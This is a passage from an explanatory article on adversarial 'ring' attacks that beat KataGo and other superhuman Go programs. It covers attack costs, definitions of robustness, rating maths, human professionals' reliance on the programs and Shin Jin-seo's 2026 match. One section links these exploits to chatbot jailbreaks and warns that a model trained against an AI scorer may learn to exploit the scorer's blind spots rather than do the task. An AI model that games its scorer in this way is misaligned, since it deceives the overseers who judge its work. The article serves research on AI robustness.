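| December 2023 network | 33,482 | Ring with a pair of cuts | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 network | 41,511 | Large ring | 3,671 | 9% |
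| Final defender | 28,296 | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 26% |
| Final defender | 28,296 | Bamboo joints | 1,401 | 5% |

These shares can understate how much compute an attack takes relative to the repair, because most of the final defender's 28,296 GPU-days went into learning to play Go in the first place. The nine rounds of defence and the eight adversaries that the defender practised against took about 4,400 GPU-days. The bamboo-joint adversary took 1,401, nearly a third as many.

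### Three definitions of robustness

Whether a repair has worked depends on its goal. No Go program is unbeatable, since a stronger program will always beat a weaker one, so Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of a robust program.

Under the first, a program is human-robust if it doesn't fail where a person would succeed. The test supposes an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand single decisions to a human of ordinary skill. If the human would consistently and intentionally do substantially better than the program at those points, the program is not human-robust. The observer chooses the points because a person couldn't be expected to know in advance when the program is about to blunder, but the human gets no hints about the right move. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's urge to capture stones that are already dead, which sometimes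 saves a ring.

The definition always refers to a particular set of opponents. Against opponents that someone can train with a reasonable amount of computing power, every repaired program fails to meet it, even when the human used for comparison is an amateur. In the ring attacks that the team illustrates, an amateur could usually capture the weak group inside the ring in time. An amateur could counter the gift attack by not giving the stones away.

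The second definition concerns the cost of an attack. Write *C(π′)* for the computation needed to train an adversary *π′*, and *I* for the computation that a player uses on each move. The training-compute robustness of a program *π* at level *p* is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\pi'}\left\{C(\pi') : \Pr(\pi' \text{ beats } \pi)\ge 1-p,\; I(\pi')\le I(\pi)\right\}$$

With *p* = 0.5, robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at least half its games without using more computation per move than the program. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments only give an upper limit. The gift adversary shows that the robustness of the December 2023 network at 512 visits is at most 1,865 GPU-days, but a better method might produce an attack with much less compute. Repeating the program's own training gives a trivial upper limit, because the copy would win half the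 games. An attack is informative when it takes far less compute than that, as those in the table do.

The third definition, inference-compute robustness, concerns how quickly a program overcomes an attack as it gets more time to think. Tseng and colleagues measure how fast a program's win rate against an attacker rises with its visits, and compare this with how fast it rises against a copy of the program whose visits stay fixed. Against the strongest adversaries, every repaired program improves more slowly than it does against its own copy.

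Increasing the May 2024 network's search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, which is four doublings, lowered the large-ring adversary's win rate from 75% to 56%. If each doubling added only 100 Elo points, a cautious estimate for KataGo, an ordinary opponent's win rate would fall from 75% to about 23%.

How well a program does can depend on which definition is used. Against the bamboo-joint attack, the final defender does fairly well on the third definition, because a little more search defeats the attack. It does badly on the other two, because the attack takes little compute to train and depends on a blunder that an amateur would avoid. The third definition may matter most to someone who always runs the program with thousands of visits, but the ninth adversary still wins at that level of search.

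### The networks of 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network is the latest KataGo network with published results of a new attack. At that time, the project had just released a larger and stronger series with 28 blocks. Tseng and colleagues left those networks out because their modified version of KataGo could not run them without further programming.

The project has changed a great deal since. KataGo's training site lists two strong new networks from March and April 2026, which contributors trained with support from the company ZhiziGo. The first official release that can run transformers came out on 29 July, and by November the highest-rated network was a transformer. According to a September update, training problems were probably keeping the transformers below their potential strength.

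David Wu's kind of repair continued after 2024. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page for networks outside the main series, describes one that competitive users tuned privately in late 2024. It warns that this network may lack later fixes, which continued through 2025, for "certain blind spot or particular misevaluation" problems. In a note on a very small network, the page also says that Go networks in general are already weak in situations with very large groups or capturing races.

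None of this shows how the current networks would do against a new adversary. The updates on the training site cover strength, speed and software and report no test against ring attacks. The site's ratings come from games in which neither side attempts one. No attack trained against the 2026 transformers appears to have been published.

The win rates from 2024 can't be applied to the current networks, which have a different design and more than two further years of training, with additional fixes. The new networks may resist all the known attacks, but the May 2023 and May 2024 networks also resisted the attacks known when they were released, and each lost to a new one. The team's own transformer lost to rings too, but it was much weaker than KataGo and had never trained on ring positions, so it is a poor guide to KataGo's current transformers.

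### Remedies still to try

Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, because the defender needed so little compute to learn to resist each fixed attack. The difficulty is the number of attacks, since the nine adversaries took an average of about 570 GPU-days each. If rings came in 729 forms, as in the simplified count given earlier, and each form needed its own adversary, finding them all would take about 414,000 GPU-days, ten times as much as the entire training of the May 2024 network. The real number could be much lower, because practice against one form gives some protection against others, or higher, because rings vary in more ways than that count allowed.

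The team therefore suggests looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, such as latent adversarial training. This method alters the values inside a network until it makes a mistake, then trains it to answer correctly despite the alteration. Each attack takes far less computation because there is no need to find a sequence of moves that leads to the mistake. KataGo's developers have full access to the network and could do this easily. The risk is that many of the alterations would not match any possible board position, and the network might learn to resist those while still misjudging real rings.

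Another proposal is to replace ordinary self-play. In a method called PSRO, a program keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly adds a new one that does well against a mixture of the others. This encourages variety, which self-play lacks. But each addition requires a search for a good reply, and that search took most of the compute in the nine-round experiment. DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, instead adjusts the learning process so that play moves towards an equilibrium rather than cycling between strategies. Stratego has far more possible games than Go, so size alone would not rule the method out. It is less clear whether it would help with rings, because it too can only correct mistakes that come up in its training games.

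The last suggestion is to keep training the victim while the attacker trains. In all the attacks so far, the adversary trained against victims that did not learn from its games. A company that runs a Go program on its own server could watch for repeated losses of the same kind and update the program before an adversary had perfected its method. That would be much harder for KataGo, which anyone can download. An attacker can train against a private copy and play no public games until the attack is ready.

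## What "superhuman" means for a program that amateurs can beat

Every KataGo network that researchers have attacked can beat the best professionals in ordinary games, yet each has lost many games to adversaries that play Go badly. The results form a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat beginners, and a beginner beats the adversary.

The team's beginner was Tony Wang. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, a news item on the first version of the research, the beginner had never played Go before the project. Wang won two games against the cyclic adversary, one with each colour, and beat the earlier pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board. In July 2024, Adam Gleave, who led the research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the team had also beaten the later adversaries "fairly easily".

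*Human games* points out one flaw in the test. The adversary's search used KataGo's policy network to predict Wang's moves, so many of its predictions must have been wrong. The team doubts that better predictions would have changed the result, because the adversary does much worse against KataGo networks it has not trained on. A good player also wouldn't need to predict a beginner's moves to win.

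### Why no single rating fits

The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings, *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, into the probability *p* that A wins. The same formula can be turned round to get the difference from a win rate:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}\qquad\qquad R_A-R_B=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In this system, if A is 200 points above B and B is 300 above C, then A must be 500 above C. The differences around a loop must therefore add up to zero. In the real loop, each player usually beats the next, so every difference would have to be positive and the total could not be zero.

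Tony Wang used the formula in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* to explain why the adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo matters. The top-ranked human had a rating of 3,828 at the time. Someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would have a rating of

$$3828+400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.035}{0.965}\approx 3252$$

Wang's own estimate of the adversary's rating was about 3,245, which would rank in the top 250. ELF is stronger than any human, so the adversary's rating should be higher. Wang and colleagues estimate ELF's rating at 4,395 or more, which would put the adversary at about 3,820, almost level with the world's best player. The adversary's results against KataGo imply a far higher rating.

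| Opponents | Opponents' rating | Adversary's result | Adversary's implied strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, 4,096 visits | about 5,120 | wins 97.3% | about 5,740 |
| ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | at least 4,395 | wins 3.5% | about 3,820 |
| The public on the Go server KGS | mixed | more than 2,300 games | 17 kyu, a novice |

Averaging these results into one rating doesn't help. Suppose a beginner has a rating of 500 (an invented figure), and the adversary plays equally many games against the beginner and the 2022 KataGo network. It loses every game to the beginner and wins 97.3% against KataGo. If the other two ratings stay fixed, the adversary's best-fitting rating is about 1,120. With that rating, it should beat the beginner 97.3% of the time and practically never beat KataGo, the reverse of what happens.

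Long chains of comparisons can be unreliable even when nobody is attacking. Wang's team tried to rate the copy of AlphaZero that Timbers and colleagues attacked. That copy had never played KataGo or a human, so the team compared it with older programs whose human rank they knew roughly. Its rating came out at 3,174 when compared with GnuGo, and at 3,419 or 3,813 when compared with Pachi, depending on how much search Pachi used. Part of this spread comes from uncertainty about how strong the older programs are against people.

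KataGo's rating still helps predict its results against people who play normally, and the 2026 series against Shin Jin-seo fits it well. But any rating depends on who the opponents were. Wang and colleagues note that people on KGS can play the same bot repeatedly and adjust to it, while the bot doesn't adjust to them. A bot's rating on a public server may therefore already reflect some exploitation.

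### The worst possible opponent

Exploitability, the most an opponent could gain against a program, also has a formula. Let *v(π, π′)* be the share of games that program *π* wins against opponent *π′* when they alternate colours, and *v\** the share that perfect play guarantees. The exploitability of *π* is

$$E(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\pi'}v(\pi,\pi')$$

A komi of 7.5 rules out draws, so two perfect players who alternated colours would each win half their games, and *v\** is 0.5. A program that loses every game to some opponent has the maximum exploitability, 0.5.

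In practice, researchers measure how the program does against one trained attacker, *a*. The program's worst result against any opponent is at least as bad as its result against *a*, so

$$E(\pi)\ge v^*-v(\pi,a)$$

This is why an attack gives only a lower bound. The 2022 network won 2.7% of its games against the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that visit count is at least 0.473. The May 2024 network won 44% against the large-ring adversary at 65,536 visits, so the bound is only 0.06, but a better attacker might win every game. For ELF, which won 96.5%, the formula gives −0.465. Exploitability is never negative, so this result gives no information about it, although the adversary's 3.5% win rate looks impressive as an Elo rating.

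A failed attack proves just as little, because the program may have weaknesses that the attacker did not find. Timbers and colleagues also attacked a chess program at several points in its training. They could exploit the version from 50,000 training steps but none from 100,000 steps or later. They think their attacker never won a first game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

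Even an exact exploitability value would reveal little about skill at Go, since KataGo, Shin Jin-seo and a beginner would all score close to 0.5. A program with low exploitability also doesn't necessarily win by a lot. When Timbers and colleagues played a nearly unexploitable program against a weak one in a small version of poker, it won only 30% of what the best possible opponent could have won against the weak program.

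### How an average hides a failure

Test results usually average over the positions that come up in normal games. The following numbers are invented, but they show how such an average can miss the rings. Suppose a program often gives one side a 99% chance of winning. In ordinary positions that side wins 99% of the time, so these verdicts are well calibrated. In positions with a threatened ring, it wins only 3% of the time. If a share *q* of the positions contain such a ring, the verdicts are right in

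$$0.99(1-q)+0.03q=0.99-0.96q$$

of all cases. With one ring in 10,000 positions, the program's overall accuracy falls from 99% to 98.99%. Someone who tested a random sample would need more than four million positions to distinguish that from 99% with reasonable confidence. Someone who knew to look for rings could find the problem with 20 positions, because the program would probably get one right at most.

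An opponent who can steer the game controls *q*:

| Share of positions with a threatened ring | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98.99% |
| 1% | 98.04% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 12.6% |

The program's skill at each kind of position is the same in every row, and only the mix of positions changes. Large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare in real games, but the cyclic adversary builds one in almost every game. The program's accuracy in normal play is therefore a poor predictor of its results against someone who knows about rings.

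### The dispute over the word

The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally described Go as "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved when its result under perfect play is known, and that nobody had solved Go, so the author changed the title. Perfect play is a much higher standard than beating people, but some researchers hold KataGo to it. *Analysing KataGo* (2025) tests how well the program finds exact solutions, because even a tiny mistake can matter in applications such as autonomous driving.

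The argument for the new title is that a superhuman player is one no human can beat, and strong amateurs beat the best Go programs. They do it repeatedly, without a computer's help during the game, against programs from several developers and even after giving handicap stones.

One commenter replied that a computer had found the method, and only after a great deal of training, so the people who use it are carrying out a machine's strategy. The post's author answered that chess players prepare with computers all the time. If someone studied Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, found a flaw in a favourite opening and won, everyone would say they had beaten Carlsen. Nobody could memorise every position that might come up, so the player would have to learn a general idea and apply it at the board, as with any tactic a teacher explains.

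The commenter thought the comparison failed at some point, since a person who could consult a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times before the game would have a doubtful claim to the win. Another commenter expected Carlsen to have an answer ready. The post's author made what I think is the most telling point in the exchange, that any flaw in Carlsen's play would probably take a very strong grandmaster to exploit, whereas the adversary that exploits KataGo loses to beginners.

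The origin of the method affects who deserves credit for it, but not whether people can beat the program. The attack is now public, and a player who learns it needs no computation. A fixed network also cannot adapt during a match as Carlsen would, which is a real weakness compared with a human champion. So if "superhuman" means that no person can reliably beat the program, the 2022 network was not superhuman. The post's wider claim about all Go programs is harder to assess now, because nobody has published an attack on the 2026 networks.

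Most people who call KataGo superhuman mean that it beats every human who plays a normal game, which is still true. David Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Gleave said his team had started to write "typically superhuman".

The team had already changed its wording once. An early version of its paper, titled *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo when it used enough search to be "near-superhuman". The team added "superhuman" to the title after the adversary could beat KataGo at much higher levels of search.

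### From Go to other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues draw a wider conclusion. If researchers cannot make a Go program robust, they argue, doing so for AI systems with more open-ended tasks will probably be harder still. They give several reasons why Go should be an easy case:

- Go programs are far better than people on average, which was much less true of image classifiers and language models when the team wrote in 2024.
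- An attacker can only make legal moves, while a chatbot has to deal with any text a user types.
- Go is a contest, so resisting an opponent is already part of playing well.
- The ring attack is a clear target, and a person can easily explain to a novice how to defend against it.

KataGo also checks its moves by searching ahead, which should catch some of its network's mistakes. Wang and colleagues chose the program because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Gleave told Scientific American that if the problem is hard to fix in Go, there is little prospect in the near term of fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give out information it should withhold.

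David Wu built KataGo to be strong, not to resist attack, so its failure may show only that strength does not guarantee robustness. Tseng and colleagues accept that the 2022 network was not designed for robustness, which gave them reason to hope that more effort would help. They made robustness the priority in nine rounds of attack and defence, but the final defender still lost to new attacks. However, the defender started from KataGo's existing network, and its training in those rounds took only about 1% as much computation as training that network had. The experiment is good evidence against adding a defence to a finished program, but weaker evidence about a program designed to be robust from the start. Tseng and colleagues think that a robust Go program may be possible with major design changes.

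Go programs may also be harder to defend than some other AI systems. One captured group can decide the whole game, and the attacker has more than a hundred moves to prepare the capture. The attacker can also practise against a private copy of the program that never changes, and every game ends in a clear win or loss to learn from. A company that runs a chatbot, by contrast, can watch for suspicious requests and update the model. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest attacking strong programs in other games to find out.

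The exploit that a second team, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind, found against AlphaZero resembles the pass attack. Their adversary fills most of the board, both players pass, and the computer's scoring gives the adversary a game that human players would have awarded to AlphaZero. Gleave and colleagues treat this as a distinct exploit, and therefore as strong evidence that this way of training programs leaves weaknesses, but the resemblance makes the evidence less independent than it first appears. It supports the view that self-play leaves errors in a network's evaluations, though it does not show that AlphaZero misjudges anything as basic as whether a large group can be captured.

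KataGo makes mistakes that an ordinary person would avoid, despite its strength at Go. Some people expected that a sufficiently capable system would stop making such mistakes, and this one clear counterexample is enough to refute that as a general rule, regardless of how Go compares with other tasks.

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that KataGo had learned something that matches the real concept of a liberty almost everywhere in normal play, and that an opponent can exploit the small difference. If so, the same thing could happen elsewhere, because a liberty is about as simple and useful as any concept in Go. KataGo should have learned it according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, held by some AI researchers, which says that different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts because those concepts fit the world best.

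David Wu replied that the running count he suspects KataGo of using is also a simple concept. Normal games contain very little evidence to distinguish it from the real one, so a slight difference in how easy the two are to learn can determine which one a network learns. If he is right, the risk is greatest where an easier rule gives the correct answer in nearly all the training examples.

Gleave and colleagues are particularly worried about AI systems that train other AI systems. Developers often use one model to score another's answers, and the second model learns to get high scores. If the scoring model has blind spots, the second model may learn to exploit them instead of doing the task, much as the adversary learned through victim-play to build rings instead of playing good Go. People can correct the scoring model when they notice this, so in many cases the blind spots may only make training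 slower and more expensive. But people must be able to recognise a bad answer, which is easy when the mistake is a captured ring of stones and much harder when the work is too complex for them to judge.

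## How far professionals rely on Go programs

Before the ring attack, professional players had good reasons to trust Go programs. The programs had beaten the best players in the world, and studying with them seemed to make people stronger. Professionals knew that the programs made mistakes, but almost nobody had won a serious game because of such a mistake.

### The defeats of Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

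In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of the time, by four games to one. Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he expected to win easily and thought the match was a casual experiment.

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game changed Lee's opinion of the program. Almost all the commentators said no human would have played it, as Dean recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), and the engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer and lost the game. He said he had thought AlphaGo worked by calculating probabilities, but after seeing this move he concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." One of DeepMind's engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Lee's first idea of how it worked was roughly right, but he had underestimated what such calculations could find.

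Ke Jie, a 19-year-old with four world titles, was confident of beating AlphaGo in May 2017 but lost all three games, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Ke told reporters after the first game that AlphaGo had still played much like a human the year before but now played like a god of Go, and he wept after the third game.

Ke had lost the first game by only half a point, the smallest possible margin. That did not mean the game was close, because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and gave up points for safety once it was ahead. In Lantz's interview *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says that people still thought Ke had a chance but that, in hindsight, he had none.

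Lee retired in 2019. He later said, "I could no longer enjoy the game," according to *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns* (2024).

### Studying with a program

Players could download superhuman programs from 2017, and professionals soon trained with them every day. *AI and intelligence* (Fanatical Futurist, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, opens KataGo each morning, looks at the blue spot that marks its recommended move, and rearranges the stones to work out why KataGo recommends it. 羊城晚报 reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with programs. *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* (Live in the Future) quotes Shin as saying that KataGo became much stronger around 2020, when he rose to number one, and that it played a large part in his rise.

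KataGo suits this kind of study because it estimates the lead in points as well as the chance of winning, and people judge a game by counting points. Morse describes the method as a series of small experiments. A player guesses that a move is half a point better, finds that KataGo rates it three points worse, and tries to work out why. Players used to need stronger opponents to answer such questions, and Western players often had to travel to Asia to find enough of them.

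The program gives a number without a reason, and even professionals cannot always explain it. towforce, in *Article* (2026), quotes another leading professional as saying that AI seems to be thinking "in a higher dimension". Lee, quoted in the same forum post, says he learned Go as an art and objects that copying moves from an answer key is "no longer art". Still, he has no doubt that Shin, today's best player, is stronger than he is. In September 2026 he compared the difference between them to that between heaven and earth, according to 장's *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]* (2026).

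Accounts differ on how much professionals copy programs. Live in the Future reports that the first 50 moves of a professional game are often identical to a program's suggestions. Morse thinks top players have mostly stopped directly applying what they learn from programs and play each other in their own way. He says they memorise fewer long opening sequences than before and more of the principles behind them. They learned from programs that a player can break off almost any standard sequence early if another part of the board matters more.

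Shin is the player most closely associated with KataGo, but he does not treat its first choice as final. According to Morse, he has sometimes said in commentaries on his own world championship games that a move KataGo recommends is one of its errors, and shown the move he considers correct. Morse gives no figures for how often this happens or how often Shin is right.

### Measuring the effect on professional play

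Researchers have tried to measure how much professionals improved. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared more than 750,000 professional moves with a program's own choices, before and after players could first obtain such a program. A move's cost is the winning chance it gives away:

$$\text{loss}(m)=W(m^*)-W(m)$$

*W(m)* is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after move *m*, and *m\** is the move the program would have chosen. If *m\** gives a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the player has lost three percentage points.

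The professionals' losses fell after the release. The players made fewer errors, and their worst mistake in each game was smaller. Their play improved most early in the game, and younger players improved more than older ones.

In a larger 2023 study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, a second team, Minkyu Shin and colleagues, analyzed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They also looked for where each game departed from all earlier ones. After AlphaGo, professionals played new moves more often, and a Go program rated those moves higher than earlier novelties.

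*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025) disputes the study's conclusion. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who trains with programs, thinks the same data suggest that the programs have had a minimal effect on human performance.

A professional's average loss per move can fall even if only the opening moves improve. In an invented example, a player makes 125 moves in a game and used to lose 0.4 points on each of the first 25 and 0.5 on each of the rest, or 60 points in all. If memorised openings cut the early losses to 0.1 points per move, the total falls to 52.5. The player has gained 7.5 points a game without getting any better at judging an unfamiliar position. Professionals' actual gains are concentrated in the early moves, which is consistent with memorisation, but a better understanding of openings would produce the same pattern.

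Both studies also use a program to rate the moves. If a professional had picked up a program's misjudgement of rings, a rating program with the same flaw would score the mistake as good play. Large rings are too rare for this to change the averages, but the studies therefore cannot show whether players have learned the programs' blind spots along with their strengths.

Agreement with a program is a cruder measure. Live in the Future cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is the Korean name for Go) in which Shin played KataGo's preferred move 37.5% of the time, compared with a professional average of 28.5%. His rate was the highest of any professional and helped earn him the nickname "Shintelligence". But some agreement would occur without copying, because many moves are obvious to every strong player, and a move KataGo doesn't prefer may be worth almost the same as the one it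 does. The difference is therefore better evidence of KataGo's influence on Shin's style than of how often he plays well.

### Faults that players already knew

The most famous mistake by a Go program came in Lee's fourth game against AlphaGo. At move 78 Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo's search had missed the move, and the program then played a series of poor ones and eventually resigned. Its search, like KataGo's, tended to neglect moves that its policy network rated as unlikely. But it took one of the world's best players to find that move, and Lee lost the next game.

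Ladders, the long diagonal chases, were a more regular problem, although beginners learn to follow them early. AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program that learned only from self-play, mastered them surprisingly late in its training, and similar open-source programs often misread them. David Wu reduced the problem in KataGo by calculating ladders separately and giving the network the result. This works because a program can follow a simple ladder almost mechanically, but it doesn't help with other long-range problems.

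Some positions were too rare or too complicated for KataGo to learn through ordinary self-play. Examples include the Flying Dagger opening and problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a famous problem from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a KataGo training run devoted to the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem. A sixth of those began at its first position, and the rest began further along in human solutions or KataGo's own preferred lines. The other 30% were ordinary games, which kept KataGo from losing its general skill.

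According to Morse, members of an online computer Go group still collect positions that KataGo misjudges, usually very complicated fights over whether a group lives, so that the developers can train the program on them. David Wu knew about the misjudgement of rings by about 2021. The programs were therefore known to have faults, but players knew of none that someone could bring about in almost every game, so it was reasonable to rely on the programs and check them in unusual positions.

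### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Ten years after Lee's match, the *Korea Economic Daily* and a textbook publisher staged a best-of-three series between Shin and KataGo in Seoul, according to 정's *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]* (2026). Shin took Black and two handicap stones, and KataGo received half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5. Organisers and commentators valued the head start at 17 to 18.5 points.

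Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and could not calculate during Shin's turns. That still allowed far more than the hundred or so visits at which the 2022 network becomes stronger than the best humans. A player could resign only when at least 30 points behind on the board or after losing a large group.

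Few people expected Shin to win. He had never beaten KataGo in practice with two stones and had a chance only with three, 羊城晚报 reports. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the Korean news agency Yonhap said the general view before the match was that one win would be a success. Morse says that Tencent's program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals at the same two-stone handicap.

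At the start of such a game, though, the program gives Black a 99% chance of winning. This estimate assumes that both sides will play roughly as the program would. Professionals with the same advantage win only about one game in ten against FineArt because they lose points during the game. The estimate may therefore be accurate for the position but still predict human results very poorly.

| Game | Date in July | Moves | Result | Shin's loss from an 18.5-point lead |
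|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 245 | Shin resigned | the whole lead |
| 2 | 19 | 290 or 299 | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 points |
| 3 | 21 | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 points |

In game 1, KataGo's second stone, at move 3, was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corners. Shin said the move wiped out all his preparation and he had even wanted to ask for a restart. He played carefully and avoided fights, but his lead slowly shrank. He had believed he could hold on if he was still about 13 points ahead in the middle of the game. At move 90 he made a slightly inaccurate push, which KataGo exploited at once, and he then had to try to kill a White group in the centre. Hong Min-pyo, the coach of the Korean national team, said during the broadcast that a win was now almost impossible. The attack failed, leaving Shin with two large groups, only one of which he could save. He resigned after KataGo captured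 the Black stones in the lower left, and apologised to the audience for losing so easily.

**Game 2.** Shin chose the Flying Dagger, the opening that had once exposed gaps in KataGo's training, this time because it fills a whole corner with largely forced moves and leaves a stronger opponent less of the board on which to catch up. Morse says Shin had memorised the right answers from KataGo, whose search makes no allowance for an opponent who has memorised a sequence. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin thought for a time that he was losing, but he calmed down, found the right reply and played the ending without a serious mistake. The game lasted about four hours and 50 minutes. Shin's win was the first by a professional against KataGo in an official game, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026).

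In game 3, KataGo changed its opening, and both sides built territory without a major fight. At move 80, Shin attacked and gained a large area from the top of the board to the centre. He then counted the score repeatedly and protected his lead until the end. He received 250 million won, including his match fee, and a Genesis G90 car.

### What Shin changed

After the series, Shin said he had simply copied AI moves, which led to heavy fighting and "frequent, easy losses". He said he had learned that building the board in his own style mattered far more than imitating a program. Since he described the losses as frequent, he was probably including his practice games as well as the first game.

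Shin's games only partly support the conclusion in Live in the Future that he lost by playing like KataGo and won by playing like a human. He began the first game cautiously, and in Morse's account he was too defensive and then felt forced to be too aggressive. In the second game he relied on a long sequence he had learned from KataGo. He kept using much of what he had learned from the program, but chose openings and plans that gave fewer opportunities for fighting.

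Shin also told the *Korea Economic Daily*, as quoted in Live in the Future, that "AI's weakness is that it is too perfect". He said that KataGo would not take unlikely gambles to turn the game around when it was behind. This follows from its search, which models the opponent as playing much like KataGo and so gives little value to a trap that only a person might fall into.

KataGo has a setting for weaker opponents. Its developers trained it on games between copies of itself with unequal amounts of search, so that the side with more search learned to play more aggressively. The strange third move of the first game made Morse think the setting was on, but he later understood that the organisers had turned such features down. He believes the setting might have won KataGo the second game. The sponsors plan another match next year, and he has heard that they may switch the setting on and let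 KataGo calculate during Shin's turns.

This makes it hard to measure the gap between Shin and KataGo from the margins. Shin lost only 7 of his 18.5 points in the third game, or about 0.06 for each of his 110 moves. Morse, who makes this calculation, doesn't believe it means the two would play a close game on nearly even terms, even though 7 points is less than the usual komi. KataGo's reluctance to gamble probably made the gap look smaller than it is, while Shin deliberately gave up some points to simplify the game, which made it look larger. Shin said that nobody can currently beat AI on even terms.

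### Two stones and nine stones

PC Gamer's headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is right only for official series. Kellin Pelrine had already beaten a KataGo bot repeatedly by capturing rings of stones, even after giving it a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, the strongest professional in the world needed a two-stone head start and still lost one game.

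The difference of eleven stones does not measure anyone's skill, because Pelrine faced an older, customised KataGo and steered it towards positions that it misjudged, whereas Shin faced a newer network in the kind of game it plays well. Morse thinks that Shin read sequences better than KataGo in all three games. He says KataGo was better at judging positions where several lines looked good and nobody could read far enough to compare them. Professionals who study with the program mainly want that judgement, which comes from the same value network that rated doomed rings as safe.

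No report of the match mentions a rule about ring attacks or any remark by Shin about them. When Lantz asked Morse, he said the weakness played no part in Shin's wins. He added that the well-known versions of the attack no longer work, and that using one would have been "lame" because people wanted to see Shin play KataGo for real.

Professionals' experience may also have made the weakness harder for them to find. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone, human opponents are almost certain that it has a good reply ready and change their plans. This assumption is usually sensible in normal games. In a ring attack, however, the program leaves its group alone because it has misjudged the danger, and a player who assumes it has a reply will never try to capture the ring.

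## How players and developers changed what they trust

The ring attack gave players good reason to doubt Go programs about large encircling groups, but little reason to doubt them about openings or endgames. Calibrated trust means relying on a program as much as its reliability in each kind of position warrants. A player with calibrated trust would doubt KataGo's evaluation of a threatened ring but still take its opening advice seriously.

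The same idea shows when a verdict is worth checking. Suppose a program's verdicts are right with probability *p<sub>k</sub>* in positions of kind *k*. Acting on a wrong verdict costs *L*, and a check that would reveal the mistake costs *c*. The check is worth making when

$$(1-p_k)\,L>c$$

In an invented example, a wrong lesson from a reviewed game wastes an hour of study, and a check takes five minutes. If the program is wrong about 1% of ordinary positions, checking one saves an average of 0.6 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. If the program is wrong about 97% of threatened rings, checking one saves an average of 58 minutes. Checking saves more time than it takes when the error rate is above about 8%.

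### Players' reactions

In April 2023, *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* reported that some Go players had dismissed the pass attack as a quirk of one ruleset. Gleave and colleagues answered that KataGo was built without any information about how people play, so its resistance to the attack under human rules was "largely a lucky coincidence". They conceded that people might have found the flaw long before if they could have won games by using it.

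The ring attack was harder to dismiss, because a captured group counts under any rules. One commentator had thought the era of human dominance was over and was "pretty surprised" (*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*). Players on the servers mostly responded by learning the trick and trying it on the bots. The title of one forum thread raised the possibility of "rank inflation", since anyone who can reliably beat a top-ranked bot gains rank without getting better at ordinary Go. These players clearly believed the weakness was real, but it is much less clear whether they became more careful when using the same programs to review their own games.

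By July 2026 the exploit had not much changed how people generally saw the programs. 羊城晚报 wrote that the Go world had long accepted that AI could not be beaten and had embraced it as a learning tool.

In his interview with Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse says he is fairly confident that KataGo plays within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfection. His estimate assumes a perfect opponent who does not know in advance where KataGo will go wrong. Morse is sure that many exploitable patterns remain, and he thinks the ring became famous because it was easy to understand.

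Morse worries more about how weaker players use KataGo. He thinks players below dan level are now far too confident that a move is right if KataGo recommends it. When he was learning, he would guess where a game had gone wrong and try something else next time. A player who looks at the program's answer first has no guess to test. KataGo is usually right about these moves, so the player rarely learns a bad one, but may not notice when the reason for a good one no longer applies.

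### Ke Jie's livestream

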